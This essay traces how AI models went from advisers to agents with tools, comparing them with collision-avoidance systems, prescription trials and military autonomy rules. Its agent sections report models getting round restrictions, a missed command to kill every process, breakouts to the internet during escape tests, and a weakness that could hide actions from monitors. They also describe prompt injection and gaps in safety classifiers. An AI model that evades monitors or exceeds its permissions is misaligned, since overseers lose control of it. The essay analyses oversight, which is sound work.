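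Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from such side effects very low. The browser offered almost no way to change anything, and WebGPT seemed far too weak to find a way round that, though a capable enough system might have. They recognised that this weakness was only a temporary protection, and wrote that the burden of proving safety should rise with a model's capabilities, for web access during training as well as after release. They also suggested tripwire tests to give early warning of a model exploiting its environment.

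### Plugins and Auto-GPT

In March 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* says users had been asking for this since the chatbot launched, because it would make many new uses possible.

The precautions differed from tool to tool. ChatGPT's new browser could make only GET requests, which ask a website to send a page, so it couldn't submit a form or complete a purchase. OpenAI noted that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The address in a GET request can still leak information, for example if text on a malicious page leads the model to put a user's account number in a link. Another tool ran the model's programs on an isolated system with no internet access. Plugins from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier had the broadest reach, since OpenAI hoped people would use them for things like booking flights and ordering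 food.

Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, and released plugins to a small group first to learn from real use. It didn't claim that its models were too weak to do harm this way, or that its tests had shown that the safeguards were sufficient. *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins*, by outside researchers, describes the restrictions on other companies' plugins as modest and the review process as frail, though it relies partly on anecdotal evidence.

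A week after the announcement, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop and let them search the web, save files and run code. It asked the user to approve each step unless the user switched on a "continuous mode". Auto-GPT often got stuck, which limited both its usefulness and the harm it could do. The program needed only a model that returned text, so OpenAI's waiting list for plugins did not restrict it.

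### A mouse and keyboard for Claude

Plugins gave a model tools designed for it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of *computer use*, which let Claude operate ordinary software. Claude looked at screenshots, counted pixels to work out where to move the cursor, and clicked or typed.

Claude was bad at using a computer at first. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, losing all the footage. In another demonstration, it switched from programming to looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

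Anthropic assigns its models AI Safety Levels, which determine the safeguards they need. It found that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained at level 2 even with computer use. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that it was probably better to introduce computer use while models needed only level 2 safeguards, because the company could start dealing with any safety problems before the stakes were too high, instead of adding the feature for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

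Anthropic had already identified *prompt injection* as one problem. This is an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in something the model will read. Anthropic kept Claude off the internet while training it to use computers, and monitored for election-related misuse after release, but left much of the protection against prompt injection to developers. *Computer use*, its guide for developers, advises isolating Claude from sensitive data and getting users' consent.

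The argument for starting early is better than simply claiming that the model is weak, because it explains why waiting could be worse. But the condition it relied on lasted only seven months. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes this as a precaution, because the company hadn't yet determined whether the model required them. Anthropic kept computer use available, and its guide for developers later included tools for the Claude 4 models. The company had never promised to withdraw the feature, and it had started early in order to be better prepared by this stage.

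By March 2026, Claude could operate its users' Macs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude asked for access before using each new application and that users could stop it at any time. Anthropic still described computer use as early and prone to mistakes.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It controlled a web browser on a remote computer, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked for confirmation before important steps such as placing an order. ChatGPT agent followed in July, adding a command line and the ability to research a subject at length.

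OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it rates dangerous capabilities, and applied the corresponding safeguards. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A system that only gives advice also poses this danger, since a person has to do the laboratory work. Still, OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to cause such harm, so it relied on safeguards when it connected the model.

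OpenAI also said at launch that ChatGPT agent would ask permission before consequential actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), an independent study of commercial agents, found no way for users to set permissions for the agent's remote browser or to approve or deny its actions there. OpenAI may have built in confirmations that the study's tests didn't trigger, but users could not choose in advance when to be asked. By contrast, the other agents in the study tended to interrupt their users constantly.

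### How users hand over control

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which then asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

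Anthropic interprets this as a gradual growth of trust. Some of the increase may instead come from who stays, because people who feel uneasy about the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session. Others may simply have found the setting. The longest stretches of independent work also grew, with the top one in 1,000 rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason. (The figure fell back somewhat afterwards, as the number of users doubled.)

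Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace advance approval with active monitoring, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

This is partly right, but the reasons people gave for interrupting have little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. These reasons suggest that people were watching whether the work was useful. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that can't be undone. If the bookkeeper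 watches payments go out and stops the model when one looks wrong, she protects later payments, but that one has already been sent.

Anthropic's data from outside companies are more reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), probably because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These classifications are rough because Claude made them and could see only part of each customer's system.

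### A program that approves for them

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. The new default on its individual and team plans is *auto mode*, in which a separate program (a classifier) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

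According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are for routine commands and deserve approval, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

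People did object to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a rejected plan may be inconvenient but not dangerous. But they suggest that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the exercise showed each tester one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give the full breakdown:

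| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were paid and worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes.

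Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

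There is still little outside research on approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that little is known about how well such users understand the actions they approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares manual approval, automated review and rules that users write in advance. Its results cast doubt on the expectation that written rules would give people stronger control.

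Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But in late October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, extending it beyond programming. It justified the change by comparing auto mode with people who click without reading. Auto mode can be much better than those people and still make serious mistakes, and the comparison is little evidence of how it would perform against a careful person who checks ten payments a day.

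### Pauses and restrictions in 2026

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were the easiest kind for a classifier to catch, because each was recognisable on its own. OpenAI found a harder case while testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but were leading towards an outcome no one would have approved.

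OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored its use, which revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to review. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after it had begun restoring limited access.

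To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. They missed a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. That report covers one monitored deployment over a few weeks, and other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

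In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

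OpenAI also made monitoring a condition of letting Astra use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, staff had looked at a warning and let the evaluation continue. Now they are expected to stop if they are unsure, although an agent could still do a great deal in an hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is probably far cheaper than paying people to approve each step.

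On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at this level as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers got the full capabilities.

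OpenAI widened access on 5 November, about nine weeks after the Critical rating, by giving a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find security flaws and turn them into working attacks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved members of OpenAI's programme for advanced security work will get access over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI restricts this capability mainly by limiting who may use the connected model.

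In between, on 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader halt, saying in a statement quoted by the Press Trust of India that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

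The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through software flaws and configuration mistakes that OpenAI says it then fixed. It found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

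Five years after WebGPT, OpenAI now bars internet access during this training, a much stricter version of the caution that Nakano and colleagues recommended for training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

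OpenAI kept offering customers new agents throughout the pause. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as near Astra's level in programming and computer use at a fifth of the price. On 26 October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it advertised for computer use "at scale". These releases could be consistent with the pause, because a finished product with its safeguards on may be safer than a stronger research model still in training. But the pause mainly affected work inside OpenAI and did not interrupt the spread of connected models.

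### From weak models to guarded ones

No one had proved the model safe before making any of these connections. The judgment that a model was too weak to do serious harm mattered most for WebGPT and Anthropic's computer use, and both developers stated that judgment openly. Plugins depended more on narrow permissions and a gradual release. The users who connected GPT-3 and ran Auto-GPT had neither argument, and their main protection was that the models didn't work very well.

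From 2025, developers' reasons for connecting models changed. OpenAI connected ChatGPT agent while treating it as High in biology, and connected GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. In both cases the company relied on refusals, monitoring and limits on who could use the most dangerous functions. The models' weakness had earlier been a reason to introduce tools, but when the models were no longer weak, neither company went back to selling only advice. They added safeguards and usually gave the models more to do.

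The belief that a system is safe therefore came later, and mattered less, than people assumed in the debate about oracles. Developers only needed to believe that the likely harms were small or controllable. They gathered more evidence as models improved, from a few paragraphs about WebGPT in 2021 to outside attacks and an experiment with over 1,000 people in 2026. Nakano and colleagues wanted this increase in evidence, but developers also gave the models broader permissions, from following links to running commands for hours.

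Defenders of gradual release can point to OpenAI's long-running model as a success. Monitored use by a small group revealed failures that the tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access and improved the safeguards before letting more people use it. A company that let the model only give advice until its tests were perfect might never have found those failures, because they appeared only when the model could act. This argument is strong when the first failures are small and happen where the developer can see them, but much weaker when they harm outsiders, as they did Hugging Face.

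Most of the reversals came after something had gone wrong. There are two partial exceptions. OpenAI took its early steps on Astra partly because of evidence about what the model could do, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The shelving is the clearest case of a developer withholding a connected model because it might not stay within its permissions. OpenAI's list of releases up to 4 November doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra.

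## Advisory systems in aviation, medicine and weapons

The United States has required large airliners to carry a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS) since the end of 1993. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are about to come too close, their systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, and each crew hears an instruction called a *resolution advisory*. For years, the system only gave advice, and pilots had to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

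### Airliners that avoid each other

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed within seven seconds. TCAS then instructed them to climb. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reports from the flight recorders that they kept descending, that the controller repeated the order, and that they ignored a second TCAS advisory, which told them to climb faster. The Boeing's crew had immediately obeyed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The collision killed all 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

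The advice would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Because TCAS coordinates two aircraft, advice that only one crew follows can be worse than none. The investigators therefore wanted clearer rules for pilots. FlightGlobal quotes them as calling TCAS "a semi-automatic system which shall serve as a last line of defence", with only one correct response to an advisory, which is to follow it. They also found the international rules ambiguous, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. (The Swiss air traffic company received the most criticism, and accepted that it had managed safety and trained its controllers badly.)

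A pilot who must always obey an advisory has little left to decide and effectively becomes a part of the system, though not a very dependable one. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a study that the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol published in April 2021, in which crews responded correctly to only 58.7% of advisories. In another 29.8%, they changed the aircraft's path but did not respond correctly.

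By then European regulators had already approved a version of TCAS for the Airbus A380 that works through the autopilot. Flight International reports that the autopilot, if on, flies the avoidance manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it, and that a pilot flying by hand gets precise guidance on a display. *AirBus Auto Pilot Mod*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces a news item that dates the approval to August 2009, about 16 years after the American requirement took full effect and seven years after Überlingen.

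Airbus argued that connecting the autopilot to TCAS would reduce overreactions and manoeuvres in the wrong direction. Much of the published evidence came later. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) describes trials in which an automatic response cut the delay to at most four seconds. TCAS already allows pilots about five seconds to begin responding, so an autopilot is only slightly faster than a good pilot, and its main advantage is consistency. The Eurocontrol figures were not available in 2009, but they suggest that Airbus had identified the right problem.

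Connecting the autopilot doesn't settle whether a pilot should follow the collision avoidance system or a controller who contradicts it. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and a crew given such an instruction today could override the autopilot to follow it. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* sets out the airline pilots' federation's conditions, which include that pilots must be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand with the same guidance.

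### Fighters that pull themselves up

The US Air Force had a stronger reason to connect its warnings, because a fighter pilot may be unconscious when one sounds. Pilots can black out in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. In *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, written before the connected system entered service, Mayer counts 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost to such crashes since 1979.

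Earlier F-16s had a ground warning that left the recovery to the pilot. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes the warning as usually late and prone to false alarms. A pilot can ignore a false warning, but a false automatic pull-up during an attack could be dangerous. The engineers who automated the recovery therefore had to build a system that almost never acts when the pilot is in control. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* says the aim is to improve safety without interfering with the pilot or reducing the aircraft's performance.

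The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes the controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Air Force Magazine describes it rescuing a pilot from a steep strafing run a fraction of a second before impact. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force developed it over about three decades, and the Air Force began fitting it in September 2014, 35 years after the F-16 entered service.

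Deaths under systems that could only warn the pilot made the case for connecting them to the controls. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a technical paper from before the system entered service, argues that any further large reduction in accidents would need a system that takes control as well as warning the pilot. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count includes unnecessary pull-ups, but these probably do little harm compared with the crashes prevented if the pilot gets the controls back seconds later.

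### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles repeat prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves her identity and names the drug. The system checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in her health, looks for dangerous combinations with her other drugs, and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new treatment, changing an existing one or renewing addictive drugs.

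The trial has three phases, and in the first a doctor must authorise every renewal. Accounts differ on how many cases doctors must review before that requirement ends. Medical Economics (2026) reports that they check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, after which the system can handle that class alone. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, says they check the first 250 patients before the renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. If there were 20 classes of drug, the first version would require 5,000 advance reviews and the second would require 250 in total.

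Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Reviewers thought 31% of the cases it referred to a doctor didn't need referral. At these rates, for every 1,000 requests, doctors would immediately approve about 655 recommendations and ask for more information on 65, and the system would refer about 87 others that reviewers thought didn't need it.

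When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This makes the system look better, but the disagreement between doctors also shows that agreement with a doctor is an imprecise measure of safety. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients were harmed. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

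Utah's regulators reported no serious incidents after about three months, but had no robust evidence of benefits. Most measures of benefit come in later phases. A doctor who authorises each renewal may also keep some of the delay the system is meant to remove, so the first phase can't fully test the main argument for the trial. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help.

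Doctors objected to both the system and how the trial began. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news, and that 11 board members asked the state to stop it because of side effects and drug interactions. None of the five people overseeing the programme was a doctor. Utah kept the trial going but took two drugs off the list and set up a working group with the board.

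In July the company expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. In October a doctor still had to approve each one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the system remained an adviser.

The state has also approved an app that writes first-time prescriptions, though for a safer kind of drug. Since 5 October, Nolla Health's app has prescribed acne treatments using photographs of the patient's face and her medical history. It can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor checks them weekly after they go out, and from then on checks at least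 10% once a month. Nolla met the licensing board first, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

It is sensible to start with a fixed number of reviews, but what they find should determine whether more are needed. If doctors disagree with 20 of the first 100 acne prescriptions, reaching 100 doesn't justify reducing oversight. Utah's rules for two later trials are better in this respect because companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

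### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the military's terms for these arrangements, drawing on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention. By analogy, a pilot who flies an advisory by hand is in the loop, and one who can override the autopilot is on the loop.

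The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. American policy therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

The shift from humans "in the loop", who approve each action, to humans "on the loop", who supervise and can override the machine, began well before language models. Sotala cites a 2012 study by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who described this shift as an American aim. In the same year, Human Rights Watch reported that operators of systems that shoot down incoming rockets had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Slow approval can kill people here, as it can in a fighter diving towards the ground. But an operator with only a few seconds can rarely do more than trust the machine, whether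 her role is to approve its action or to stop it.

Governments have been most definite about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reports that the Chinese government's summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he also said neither country had been about to hand control to an AI, so the statement did not require either to change its plans.

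The statement has no provision for inspection and covers only the decision. An AI system could still identify an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response to a president with minutes to decide. This purely advisory system would comply with the statement, but automation bias could give its recommendation enormous influence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over connecting a general model to weapons led to a lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

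In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but his objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that these weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems aren't reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

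The Pentagon answered that soldiers can't depend on a supplier's permission. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche is quoted arguing for the government that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the Pentagon's position, arguing more generally that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

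On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order excluding Claude from defence contracts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read this second law as not requiring bad intent, so a reasonable fear that the model would refuse was enough. Anthropic asked for a rehearing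 in October. The Pentagon has stopped using its products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on weapons than their dispute suggests. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that it was using any leading AI model in such a weapon. The two sides disagreed about who decides when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about military operations and is accountable to elected officials. Neither can judge reliability well without the other, so the refusal of joint research is the most regrettable part of the dispute.

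Claude's uncontroversial role included helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The military says that people made the final decisions. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't prove that officers checked carelessly, because many can work in parallel and they may have studied some targets for months. But a rule requiring human involvement wouldn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

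### Why the older systems were easier to judge

The aviation systems and those in the prescription trials have narrow tasks. TCAS calculates how an aircraft should climb or descend, Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up, and Doctronic's system renews a prescription or refers the patient. Engineers and regulators can list most of the ways such a system could go wrong and usually tell afterwards whether it did. Flight recorders show what TCAS instructed and what the aircraft did. A doctor can review a renewal in minutes, although harm to the patient may take longer to appear.

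In aviation, waiting for a pilot to act added to the danger, and people could compare records of the machine's mistakes with records of pilots reacting too late. Doctronic claims that waiting also endangers patients who run out of medicine, but its evidence is weaker so far. Weapons are only partly similar. A missile defence system may have no time to wait for a person, but people can disagree about whether a strike was justified even when they know exactly what the weapon hit.

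General AI systems mostly lack these advantages. The bookkeeper's model can pay a supplier, write to a customer or change the firm's software, and nobody can list every mistake it might make with those permissions. Some errors, like the omission in the plan to cut supply costs, would leave no obvious trace. If she approves an invoice late, the firm loses some time, but nobody dies. The usual argument for removing her is that it saves money. Competitive pressure makes that argument persuasive, but it doesn't make the system safer.

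The older systems also stayed the same long enough to build up a record. Pilots flew with TCAS for about 16 years before the A380's autopilot could follow it, whereas AI developers now replace their leading models every few months. A record from last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's. Even in Utah, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overly cautious. That may be the right correction, but the doctors' 91% agreement was measured before any such change.

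General systems could still be connected one narrow task at a time, which would make the older cases a better guide. For example, the firm could measure the model's mistakes in paying regular suppliers at their usual account numbers and compare them with the bookkeeper's. This works only if the model's permissions are as narrow as the task. A failing collision-avoidance computer can't act outside its task, but a general model with a bank login and an inbox can do many things the comparison didn't cover.

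### Keeping general AI advisory by rule

Margaret Mitchell and co-authors argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow with the control they hand over. They would rule out systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, but allow less autonomous agents under human control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The computers were advisory, and people had independent evidence to compare with the advice. Someone whose only information came from an AI would have much less chance of stopping such a mistake.

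Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls tool AI, but not systems with all three at full strength. A very capable general adviser would be acceptable if it had little autonomy, and so would a highly autonomous system that could only drive a car. He would enforce the limit with caps on computing power and strict legal liability for developers who combine all three.

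The main objection to such rules is that they are hard to verify, since somebody can connect an advisory model the day after an inspection. Verification is difficult even between partners. The court in California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. One developer's refusal also doesn't bind its rivals. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

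Limits on computing are easier to check because large data centres are hard to hide, but they don't target autonomy. They would let a model below the limit run as an agent while blocking one above it that might only answer questions. Aguirre can reply that his limits would still prevent the most dangerous systems from being built, leaving fewer models to monitor. That is a reasonable defence, but the limits would then protect people by making AI less capable, and keeping it advisory would add little.

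Inspectors could instead check the actuators. The A380's autopilot could follow TCAS only after a regulator had approved the connection, and Doctronic needed Utah to waive a law because American states allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. A model that prescribes a drug can't do much if the pharmacy won't accept the prescription. Banks could similarly require a person's approval for unusual transfers, and arms procurement rules can specify what a weapon may do by itself. This approach covers far less of what happens online, where nobody needs a license to send emails or run code.

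It also depends on what counts as a person's approval. Each of Nolla's acne prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, but after the first 100 patients the app will send prescriptions to the pharmacy before any clinician has looked at them.

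## How much evidence of safety would justify connecting

System administrators often automate a job in two steps. First they write a program that works out an answer, such as which old files to delete, and check its answers for a while. Once the answers are reliably right, they let the program delete the files itself. Utah's acne trial follows much the same rule with its 100 advance reviews. The bookkeeper would be following it too if she handed over the bank login after a year of good advice.

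Administrators who work this way still get surprises, but the rule works fairly well for them because they usually understood the job before they automated it. They can also read the program, and it runs the same code whether or not anyone is watching. The bookkeeper can't read a language model the way an administrator reads code, so her confidence depends almost entirely on its record.

### What a clean record proves

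Suppose an adviser has a fixed chance p of giving a harmful answer each time, independently of its other answers. The chance that n answers in a row are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so it counts against large values of p. By the usual convention, one rules out any p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

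(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 good answers and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At that rate, a connected system that took a million actions would fail about 300 times. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show it.

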